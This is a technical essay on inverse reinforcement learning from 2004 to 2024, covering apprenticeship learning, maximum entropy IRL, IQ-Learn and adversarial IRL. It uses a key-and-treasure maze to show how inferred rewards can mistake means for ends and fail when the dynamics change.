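Every row satisfies the condition V(N) ≤ V(K) ≤ V(D) ≤ V(T), and no row is the true reward. At λ = 0.95, the algorithm returns −1 for being without the key and 0 everywhere else, including the treasure room. This reward scores 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The true reward scores 0.271 − 0.95 = −0.679, which is worse than the all-zero reward. Rewarding the treasure scores badly because it raises the value of every state on the way there, so the gaps between states are small. A penalty in N lowers only the value of N, which creates a large gap there. Following Zhu and colleagues' advice to set λ just below λ_max, which is 1 here, produces this penalty-only reward.

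An agent trained on the λ = 0.95 reward fetches the key but then has no reason to open the door, because K, D and T are all worth 0. The demonstrated behaviour is optimal under this reward, but so is fetching the key and never collecting the treasure.

The reward at λ = 0.5 gives −1 in N, K and D and 0 in T, which is the true reward minus 1 for every step before the end. Agents with this reward go straight to the treasure room, including in both altered mazes from the first section. They go wrong if the maze offers another way to finish, such as an exit in N that ends the episode. Leaving then gives a return of −1, whereas going for the treasure gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, so the agent leaves. Under the true reward, leaving gives 0 and going for the treasure gives 0.729.

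These answers depend heavily on the bounds. Zhu and colleagues allow an observer who knows that rewards cannot be negative to replace the lower bound with 0. With that bound, only the treasure has a positive coefficient in the maze, and the algorithm returns exactly the true reward for any λ below 0.271. If the algorithm is instead allowed to reward the end state, where the agent stays forever, that state gets a coefficient of 2.439 and is the only one with a reward for λ between 1 and 2.439. The log is the same in all these cases, so the observer's choice of bounds and λ determines whether the algorithm rewards the key, the treasure or the end state.

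Zhu and colleagues also extend the method to demonstrators who pursue a series of conflicting subgoals, as animals do in some behavioural experiments. A single reward fitted to the whole log would probably be zero everywhere, so they cut the log into segments and fit a separate reward to each. Within a segment, they use only the states visited there and treat any action that leaves those states as having no effect. If an observer cuts the key maze's log at K, the first segment contains only N and K, and the sum of the gaps is r(K) − r(N). For any λ below 1, the algorithm then assigns a reward of 1 to having the key and −1 to lacking it. This reward fairly describes what the agent was pursuing at the time, but it makes having the key an end.

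### Abbeel and Ng's alternative

This is a problem only if the reward has to be right. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) accepted that their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward, but proved that the policy it returns performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), where the weight vector w has length at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the expected discounted sums of each feature when an agent follows it, so the policy's value is w·μ. If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of their two policies differ by at most ε for every such w, including the expert's, whatever it is.

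The algorithm finds such a policy in rounds, which Ge, in the slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is best for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

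When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert, or better, under any reward built from these features. Some mixture of those policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode, therefore has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert.

The key maze shows how this method treats means to an end. Each of the states N, K, D and T has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The expert's feature expectations are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The initial policy tries the locked door forever, so its feature expectations are 10, 0, 0 and 0.

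| Round | w(N) | w(K) | w(D) | w(T) | Margin | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 9.11 | fetch the key and stand still |
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5.83 | go to the doorway and stand still |
| 3 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.17 | 4.27 | fetch, open, enter and collect |

The first guess rewards the key more than the treasure, because the expert reaches the key sooner and discounting gives earlier visits more weight. An agent trained on this reward holds the key for ever, which the expert didn't do. The next guess must also score the expert above this agent, so the key's weight becomes negative. The same happens to the doorway's weight one round later. After the third round the learner behaves exactly like the expert, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

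The view that any fitting reward will do is most convincing here, because the next round corrects any error in the reward that changes what the learner does in this world, and an error that never changes its behaviour does no harm. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, adds that finding the true reward matters less in robotics, where designers often treat the reward as a means of getting the behaviour they want. But in finance the rewards are real money, and he sees less sense in inferring them from behaviour.

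The method also needs little computation and little data. Parr gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows with k log k for k features, and with (1/ε²) log(1/ε) as the allowed error ε shrinks. Ge notes that the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many features there are, not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. One minute of simulated highway driving was enough to learn a driving style, using five features for lanes and shoulders and ten for the distance to other cars.

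However, the argument does not justify using every reward that fits. The λ = 0.95 reward and the all-zero reward both fit, yet an agent trained on either may never reach the treasure, even in the original maze. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee comes from comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's, which Ng and Russell's linear program does not do.

### Where the guarantee ends

Feature expectations depend on the dynamics as well as the policy. When the dynamics change, the observer no longer knows what the expert's feature expectations would be, so the learner has nothing to match. In the maze with an exit, for example, leaving at once is worth −0.57 under the weights from round 3, and going for the treasure −1.42. An agent that retrains on those weights leaves, although a copy of the matched policy would still collect the treasure.

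Engineers have nevertheless reused learned weights in new surroundings. Ge describes a project that used weights learned from driving in one car park to plan routes through another. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng used a walk across a simple board, with about 20 labelled footsteps, to learn how a four-legged robot should trade off 25 features, and then planned paths over other terrain. The car-park features included the path's curvature, its smoothness and its distance from obstacles. A driver plausibly cares about these at every moment and in every car park, so the learned reward is less likely to include something that is only a means, like a key. The people who chose the features had therefore already largely separated ends from means.

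A poor choice of features removes the guarantee even in the original maze. Suppose the only feature is whether the agent holds the key, and the expert keeps it until the episode ends. The expert's feature expectation is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. An agent that fetches the key and then stands still for ever has a feature expectation of 9. If it does this in 27.1 per cent of episodes and otherwise never leaves N, its average is also 2.439, although it never collects treasure. Abbeel and Ng's proof does not apply here, because the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

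Parr says a reward recovered by IRL can be optimised on different hardware or used to understand why people act as they do. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers neither use, because different hardware usually means different dynamics, and understanding why people act as they do requires the true reward.

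## 2008 to 2016: noisy demonstrators, and values mistaken for rewards

Ng and Russell's condition assumes an expert who never makes a mistake, so one wrong turn in the log can violate it. If a driver takes the motorway from a junction on Monday and the back road from the same junction on Tuesday, both choices are optimal only under a reward that makes the two routes equally good. With enough such mistakes, only rewards that make everything equally good still fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem with records of real driving, which they call "inherently noisy and imperfect". They replaced the perfect expert with a probabilistic one, who takes better routes more often but could take any route.

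Their method also resolves an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's. Many policies can have the same feature expectations as the expert, and feature matching alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over decision sequences with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice assumes as little as possible beyond the matched features. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence: if an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the highest-entropy guess minimises the expected log loss, which penalises giving low probability to what actually happens.

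### The soft Bellman equation

The version that most later work builds on comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], summing over the actions a

The Q part favours the best action, and the log part is the entropy, which favours spreading the choice. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) must be the same for every action in the state. Call this common number V(s). Then

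log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) must be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over the actions a

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

The last two lines are the soft Bellman equation, and its solutions are the soft Q-value and soft value. It differs from the ordinary equation only in using log-sum-exp instead of the maximum over actions. Kang shows that the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and that the equation still has exactly one solution. A more general version multiplies the entropy bonus by a temperature, which is 1 here. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as halving the temperature.

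Economists reach the same formula without assuming that the agent values randomness. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent can see. Kang proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale. An observer therefore can't tell from the log whether a driver took the back road at random or for a good reason that nobody recorded.

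### What the demonstrator's mistakes reveal

In the key maze at temperature 1, a treasure worth 1 hardly matters beside the noise. The demonstrator enters the treasure room on only 22 per cent of the steps it spends in the doorway, because waiting there keeps the entropy bonuses coming. A treasure worth 50 gives a more competent demonstrator:

| State | Soft V | Action | Soft Q | log π | Probability |
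|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key) | 36.501 | fetch | 36.475 | −0.026 | 97.4% |
| | | try door | 32.851 | −3.650 | 2.6% |
| K (key in hand) | 40.528 | open | 40.510 | −0.018 | 98.3% |
| | | wait | 36.475 | −4.053 | 1.7% |
| D (doorway) | 45.011 | enter | 45 | −0.011 | 98.9% |
| | | wait | 40.510 | −4.501 | 1.1% |
| T (treasure room) | 50 | collect | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The log probabilities of the three mistakes are almost exactly 50 times their advantages in the original maze, which were −0.0729, −0.081 and −0.09. An observer who counts how often the demonstrator makes each mistake has therefore measured the mistakes' advantages.

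A perfect demonstrator's log shows which action is best but not by how much, so it could not reveal a plain bonus for picking up the key. The softmax demonstrator's log does reveal it, because a bonus of 5 for that step reduces how often the demonstrator tries the locked door from 2.6 per cent of the time to 1.6 per cent. Potential-based shaping still stays hidden because it doesn't change the soft advantages.

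To get from advantages to rewards, the observer has to rearrange the equations:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

For fetching the key, this gives −0.026 + 36.501 − 0.9 × 40.528, which is 0, the true reward. But the observer needs to know V to do this sum, and can get only π and the transition probabilities from a long enough log. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function of the state can serve as V. An observer who skips the correction mislabels a value or an advantage as a reward.

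### Reading behaviour one step at a time

One way to skip it is to assume that the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp r(s,a). This is correct for a demonstrator who cares only about the next step, since its Q-values are its rewards. But a demonstrator who looks further ahead chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so the learned reward is the Q-value plus some function of the state. In the maze, the learned reward for fetching the key is 3.62 higher than for trying the door, although both actions have a true reward of 0.

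Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. They mean the maximum-entropy model of whole trajectories, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. The probability of a softmax demonstrator's trajectory has a similar formula, with π(a|s) in place of exp r(s,a) at each step. Matching the two formulas factor by factor makes π(a|s) proportional to exp r(s,a), so the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward of each action.

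The factors don't have to match, though, as long as the trajectories do. Suppose that the treasure is worth 5, there is no discounting, and the demonstrator has four steps, just enough to collect it. There are 15 possible sequences of actions. The one that collects the treasure has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the others each have a weight of 1. Seven sequences begin by fetching the key, including the successful one, and eight begin by trying the door. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator fetches first with probability 154/162, or 95 per cent. A short-sighted demonstrator would fetch first half the time, because neither action gives an immediate reward. So the trajectory model does account for later rewards here, and Cao and colleagues say in their appendix that it is consistent with a softmax demonstrator when the dynamics are deterministic.

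Their remark matters much more when chance is involved. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between a certain prize of 2 and a coin toss for 4 or nothing, again without discounting. Each option is worth 2 on average, so a softmax demonstrator picks each half the time. Given the true rewards, the trajectory model assigns a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 to the certain prize and ½e⁴ + ½ ≈ 27.8 to the toss. It therefore predicts the toss 79 per cent of the time, as if the demonstrator could influence the coin.

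A learner with this model has to distort the rewards to explain the real choices. Winning and losing the toss are equally common in the log, so the model can fit only if both outcomes have the same reward. The learner therefore infers that the demonstrator doesn't care whether it gets 4 or nothing.

Cao and colleagues derive the general result for a variant of guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel that fits the trajectory model using sampled trajectories. In their variant, which includes the transition probabilities, the best-fitting reward equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), plus a number that depends only on the time step. This explains the coin toss, because once the coin has landed the demonstrator has no choice left, so its advantage is 0 whether it won or lost. Cao and colleagues warn that rewards learned in this way may not carry over to agents with different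 transition probabilities.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's causal-entropy version of 2010 avoids this mistake. According to Gleave and Toyer, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. The learning algorithm starts with a guess at the reward weights and solves the soft Bellman equation for them over the full horizon. It then adjusts the weights to bring the resulting feature expectations closer to the demonstrator's, and repeats. Given the true rewards, the model predicts the coin toss half the time, so the true rewards fit. Many other rewards fit too, but the model doesn't require the learner to mistake value for reward. The criticism that the method is short-sighted therefore applies to the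 trajectory model in a world with chance, but not to the causal-entropy version.

### Planning with Q-values and with advantages

A learner that assumes a short-sighted demonstrator can't distinguish Q-values from advantages, because the two differ only by V(s) and so predict the same choices in every state. But the difference matters a great deal when an agent plans with them as rewards. The simplest example is the original maze, with a treasure worth 1 and a demonstrator who always takes the best action. Q* and A* denote that demonstrator's Q-values and advantages.

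With Q* as the reward, waiting in the doorway gives 0.81 per step, so waiting forever is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. Entering gives 0.9 and collecting the treasure then gives 1, so doing both is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The agent therefore fetches the key, opens the door and stands in the doorway forever. With A* as the reward, every step of the correct plan gives 0 and every mistake gives a negative number, so the agent behaves correctly.

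| Maze | Plan from N | Value under the true reward | Value with Q* as the reward | Value with A* as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fetch, open, enter, collect | 0.729 | 2.916 | 0 |
| | fetch, open, stand in the doorway for ever | 0 | 8.019 | −0.729 |
| Open door | fetch, open, enter, collect | 0.729 | 2.916 | 0 |
| | walk through the open door, enter, collect | 0.81 | 2.276 | −0.0729 |
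| | fetch, open, stand in the doorway for ever | 0 | 8.019 | −0.729 |

Q* fails as a reward because adding it up over time counts the same future reward more than once. The 0.81 for waiting in the doorway is the discounted value of a treasure that the agent could still collect. If the agent waits again, it receives another 0.81 for the same treasure, and it never has to collect it. The same numbers would work as Q-values, since an agent that took the action with the highest Q* in each state would go straight to the treasure.

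A* avoids the double counting because it is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential, which subtracts from each step's reward the value of the state that the step leaves. In the original maze, every plan from N is therefore worth exactly 0.729 less under A* than under the true reward.

Q* lacks the charge, and no other potential can turn the true reward into Q*. Waiting in D has a true reward of 0 and a Q* of 0.81, so the potential would have to satisfy 0.9Φ(D) − Φ(D) = 0.81, which gives Φ(D) = −8.1. For entering, Q* exceeds the true reward by 0.9, so Φ(T) would have to be −8. But for collecting the treasure, Q* equals the true reward, and since the end state's potential is 0, Φ(T) would have to be 0 instead.

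### Why advantages do not transfer

With A*, too, the agent makes a mistake in the open-door maze by fetching the unnecessary key. It does so because fetching the key still has an advantage of 0, while trying the door still has an advantage of −0.0729, although trying the door now leads straight to the doorway.

Planning with the A* table reproduces the demonstrator's old behaviour under any dynamics. No entry in the table is positive, and the demonstrator's best actions all have an entry of 0, so an agent that sticks to those actions gets the highest possible total, 0, wherever they now lead. This makes A* safer than the crudely shaped reward that sent an agent back and forth for the key in the returning-key maze. With A*, the agent in that maze opens the door and collects the treasure. But the main reason for inferring a reward was to do better than a copy of the policy when the world changes,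 and A* can't do that because it only encodes the same policy.

For a softmax demonstrator, the equivalent mistake is to output log π as the reward. A softmax agent that plans with log π copies π exactly under any dynamics. If every state has value 0, the soft Q-values are log π(a|s), and the soft value of each state is log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which is consistent. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the agent's values and its policy is π. Kang makes the same point about adversarial IRL, whose learned score at its ideal solution is the soft advantage, so extracting a reward requires further assumptions.

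### Learning Q first and subtracting the future

A more careful method, inverse Q-learning (Kalweit and colleagues, 2020), estimates Q and then computes the rewards from it. It takes the differences between Q-values in a state from the differences in log π, subtracts the discounted value of the next state for each action, and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards. Because it solves the decision problem only once, it can be several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy IRL. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to animals whose goals change over time.

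With two actions a and b in a state, those equations fix only r(s,a) − r(s,b). Adding the same number to both rewards still satisfies them, so the solver determines the overall level of reward in each state. This matters for the animal studies because the reward is itself the finding. The extended method predicted held-out behaviour of mice in a 127-node labyrinth better than an earlier method that lets goals drift smoothly. Such a test can show that the model has the differences between actions right, but not whether a mouse values a place for itself or as a way to somewhere else, because shaped versions of the reward predict exactly the same choices.

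Garg and colleagues proposed inverse soft Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, in 2021. As Kang describes it, the learner adjusts a single function Q, which determines both a softmax policy and a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

Defining the reward as Q(s,a) minus the discounted soft value of the next state makes the soft Bellman equation true for whatever Q the learner chooses, so the learner never has to guess a reward and solve the whole decision problem to test it. The learner chooses Q to maximise the expected discounted total of this reward along the demonstrator's paths, minus the soft value of the starting state, minus a penalty on large rewards. Apart from the penalty, this objective measures how well the policy fits the log. Each step's reward already subtracts the value of the next state, so subtracting the value of the starting state as well leaves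 one Q(s,a) − V(s) for each step, which is the log probability of the demonstrator's action.

IQ-Learn thus performs the subtraction that the one-step reading omits, but it can still subtract the wrong values. Suppose that the learner adds an arbitrary function c(s) to every Q-value in each state. The soft value of the state rises by c(s) too, so the policy and the fit to the log stay the same. The recovered reward changes by

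c(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) c(s′)

which is potential-based shaping with −c as the potential. If c happens to be −V, the learner's Q is log π, all its values are 0, and after a correct subtraction the "reward" is the advantage again.

Only the penalty separates these candidates, and Kang stresses that the resulting choice reflects the method and is not evidence about the demonstrator. In the key maze with a treasure of 50, the penalty wrongly favors log π over the true reward. The simplest penalty is a quarter of the squared reward, averaged over what the demonstrator does. The true reward incurs a penalty of 50²/4 = 625 every time the demonstrator collects the treasure. The reward log π incurs an average penalty of less than 0.1 per step, because its large entries belong to mistakes that the demonstrator rarely makes.

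Both rewards fit the log perfectly, so the penalty decides between them, and it rules out the true one. If the end state keeps its value of 0, the perfectly fitting reward with the smallest penalty gives the treasure at most about 1.05. It also gives each step of waiting in the doorway a reward below −4. If we took this reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants, we would conclude that the demonstrator hates waiting and has little interest in the treasure.

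## 2017 to 2025: restricting the reward to states

When many rewards fit the log equally well, an observer can choose between them by penalizing large rewards, but in the key maze this leads to a bad choice. The observer can instead restrict the kind of reward that the learner may return. Fu and colleagues took this approach in 2017 with adversarial IRL (AIRL), whose main version returns a reward that depends only on the current state. Such a reward can't be an advantage, because an advantage differs between actions in the same state.

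The aim was to recover a disentangled reward. A recovered reward is disentangled for a set of dynamics if it yields the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The best policy here maximises reward plus the bonus for randomising, so it is the policy a softmax demonstrator follows.

### Learning a reward from a classifier

Adversarial IRL trains two learners against each other. One is a policy π that tries to behave like the demonstrator. The other is a classifier D, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

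1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Convert the discriminator's output into a reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is high for steps that look like the demonstrator's.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to step 1.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

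D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The policy's own probabilities are already known, so the discriminator only has to learn the score f. Putting this formula into step 3 gives a reward of f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The −log π term is the soft Bellman equation's bonus for randomising, and f takes the place of the reward in that equation.

If training succeeds and the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is ½ at every step. Then exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), so f is log π(a|s), the soft advantage. An agent that plans with this score only copies the demonstrator's old policy, as the previous section explained. Fu and colleagues call this a heavily "entangled" reward. They use the unrestricted version when they want to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment, where entanglement does no harm.

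Their experiments include two related methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, also trains a policy against a discriminator but gives the discriminator no special form. At the end of training, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning, has the special form but scores whole trajectories instead of single steps, which makes its estimates noisy.

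### Splitting the score into a reward and a value

Making f itself depend only on the state would not work, because the discriminator needs a different score for each action. Fu and colleagues instead split the score in two:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the recovered reward, which the observer keeps. The other two terms are potential-based shaping, with h as the potential, and the observer discards h. Since g(s) is the same for every action, only h can account for the demonstrator's preference for one action over another, and only through the states that the actions lead to. When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so setting g = r and h = V gives the right score for every step.

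The softmax demonstrator's choices in the key maze with a treasure worth 50 show how this works. In N, fetching leads to K and trying the door leads back to N. The scores for both actions contain g(N) and −h(N), which cancel when we subtract one from the other:

0.9 × [h(K) − h(N)] = −0.026 − (−3.650) = 3.624

So h(K) is 4.027 higher than h(N), which is exactly the difference between their soft values. The same subtraction in K and D gives the other differences in h. The mistake in each state leaves the agent where it was, so its score is g(s) − 0.1h(s). Adding 0.1h(s) to the log probability of the mistake therefore gives the reward. Here x stands for h(N), which is still unknown:

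| State | log π of the mistake | h | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key) | −3.650 | x | 0.1x − 3.650 |
| K (key in hand) | −4.053 | x + 4.027 | 0.1x − 3.650 |
| D (doorway) | −4.501 | x + 8.510 | 0.1x − 3.650 |

The rewards in N, K and D are equal whatever x is, so the key gets no reward of its own and all of its usefulness goes into h. This is a large improvement on a perfect expert's log, which is also consistent with a small reward for every step spent holding the key. Here, even a small reward like that would change how often the demonstrator waits in K.

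The method depends on observing the demonstrator's mistakes. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the software library imitation, which implements AIRL, lists a stochastic expert policy as a requirement. In 1,000 runs of the maze at this level of noise, the demonstrator would try the locked door about 27 times and wait with the key in hand about 18 times. Chance variation in those counts gives the difference between g(N) and g(K) a standard error of about 0.3, which is small compared with the treasure's value of 50. But if the treasure were worth 100, the demonstrator would try the door less than once in 1,000 runs on average, and the observer would be in almost the same position as one watching a perfect expert.

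### Linked states and the two theorems

The argument that worked for N and K extends to other environments. Suppose that two state-only rewards, r and r′, lead to the same softmax policy. Their soft Q-values can differ only by some function Φ of the state, which means that

r′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for every action a

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either. With deterministic dynamics, Φ must therefore be the same in every state the agent can reach in one step from s.

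Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The decomposability condition is that every state is linked to every other. If it holds, Φ must be the same everywhere, and r′ can differ from r only by a constant. They use this to prove Theorem 5.1: if the true reward depends only on the state and the condition holds, any state-only reward that explains the behaviour in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics. The condition holds, for example, in an environment where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can stay put in each of them.

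Theorem 5.2 is the converse. It states that when the true reward is state-only, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also be state-only. In the proof's example, an agent starts in state S and can go to A, for a reward of 1, or to B, for a reward of −1, before returning to S. Attaching these rewards to the actions that lead to A and B, instead of to the states, produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with this recovered reward goes to B every time and receives a true reward of −1 on each visit.

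The theorem holds for rewards on states and actions, and a different change of dynamics gives a shorter proof. If the dynamics change so that all the actions in a state lead to the same next state, an agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between them, so a disentangled reward must be the same for each action. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that also depend on the next state. It is too strong for these rewards, because a state-only reward plus an intact shaping term gives the right policy under any dynamics.

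### The end state

N, K, D and T are all linked, because N can lead to N or K, K to K or D, and D to D or T. The end state is not linked to any of them, because only T leads to it and T leads nowhere else. The maze therefore fails the decomposability condition, which is why x stayed unknown in the table above.

More than one state-only reward can still fit the same behaviour. With the treasure worth 1 again and the temperature lowered to 0.02, behaviour is the same as with a treasure worth 50 at temperature 1. Φ must have a single value c in N, K, D and T, while the end state keeps a potential of 0. The state-only rewards that fit are therefore −0.1c in N, K and D, and 1 − c in T. If c = 1, the reward is −0.1 for every step before the treasure and 0 for the treasure, and it fits as well as the true reward does.

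All of these rewards give the right plan in the open-door and returning-key mazes, because none of them treats the key as special. They disagree when the maze has an exit in N that ends the episode:

| c | Reward in N, K and D | Reward in T | Value of going for the treasure | Value of leaving by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.729 | 0.1 |
| 0 (true reward) | 0 | 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
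| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.229 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.271 | −0.1 |

An agent trained on the last reward leaves at once, and so does any agent with c above 0.81. That reward describes an agent that wants the episode to end and goes to the treasure room because it is the only way out. The observer has worked out that the key is not the goal but can't tell whether the goal is the treasure or the end of the episode.

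Fu and colleagues write that adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy. Like Ng and Russell's condition, this holds only if the process never ends. In the key maze, an observer who assumes that constants don't affect the best policy will miss the difference between the rows above.

A log from the maze with the exit would distinguish a demonstrator who wants the treasure from one who only dislikes delay, because N could then lead to either K or the end state. At this noise level, the first would almost never leave and the second almost always would.

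### The experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested the restriction on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. A single state gave a reward of 1, and the rest gave none. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version with a reward on states and actions recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained agents on each recovered reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. This is to be expected, because the state-action reward reproduces the old policy, and a policy that suits one random set of transitions is of little use in another.

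The larger tests used simulated robots with continuous movement. In the maze task, a point had to reach a goal behind a wall. During training it had to go round the wall on the left, and for the test the researchers moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. In the ant task, a four-legged robot learned to run, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, which the IRL methods never saw. The scores below are means of five runs, and higher is better:

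| Method | State-only reward? | Maze with the moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | no | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | no | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL performed almost as well as training on the true reward. The other methods had learned to favour the old path, which the wall now blocked. This is the same distinction as in the key maze, with the old path as the means and the goal position as the end.

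The ant result is weaker. State-only AIRL was the only method that got the ant to move forward. This ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. But it scored only about 41 per cent as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Either the recovered reward was still wrong in some way or it was harder to learn from, and the score alone doesn't show which.

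GAN-GCL did badly whether or not its reward was restricted to states. Fu and colleagues note that it also performed poorly in the original tasks. The restriction helps only if the learner can explain the original behaviour.

Fu and colleagues also note that in adversarial training, the discriminator learns to separate the demonstrator from the current policy and can forget the mistakes of earlier policies. A new agent will make those early mistakes again, and the final reward may no longer penalise them. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on steps from the previous 20 rounds.

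### Replacing decomposability with a rank condition

Critics of AIRL have attacked the decomposability condition as too idealised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace it with a condition on the transition matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. The condition is

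rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. In this case, it equals the number of states minus the number of separate sets of states that the process can enter and never leave. The condition therefore holds if there is only one such set.

They average the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1 over the demonstrator's actions, which gives (γP − I)Φ = b, where b is the recovered reward minus the true one. They conclude that if P − I has rank |S| − 1 and γ is close to 1, Φ must be nearly constant, so b is a constant too.

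They also give an example with three states that satisfies decomposability but fails the rank condition. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and each outer state leads only to itself. All three are linked through the middle state, but the process can get stuck in either outer state, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

Whether this is a counterexample depends on which actions the middle state offers, which P does not record. Suppose it offers three actions, one for each destination, and the demonstrator takes them equally often. The shaping argument then forces Φ to be the same in all three states, and Theorem 5.1 gives the right answer. Now suppose the middle state offers a single action with a random outcome. The demonstrator has no choices to make, so its behaviour is consistent with every reward. The links are the same in both cases, so decomposability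 is too weak when single actions have random outcomes. P is also the same, so no condition on P alone can distinguish the two cases.

The key maze shows a more serious problem. It has five states, counting the end state, and only the end state traps the agent, so its P − I has rank 4 and the maze passes the test. But a reward of −0.1 per step fits the behaviour as well as a reward of 1 for the treasure, and these two rewards do not differ by a constant.

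The proof is faulty because Zhang and colleagues derive (γP − I)Φ = b but then solve it with b set to zero. This assumes what they set out to prove, that the recovered reward is already the true reward. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I has full rank, so every b has exactly one matching Φ and the averaged equation excludes no value of b. Averaging over actions removes the comparison between actions that Theorem 5.1 depends on. A sound condition would keep that comparison by requiring that only a constant Φ have the same expected value at the next state for every action in each state. Cao and colleagues had already studied the recovery of state-only rewards in 2021.

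Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often the rank condition holds when the dynamics are unknown. They treat P as random and give each state a flat prior, under which every probability distribution over next states is equally likely. They then study the singular values of P − I, because a matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. They prove that one singular value of P − I is zero and that, with high probability, all the others are within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1.

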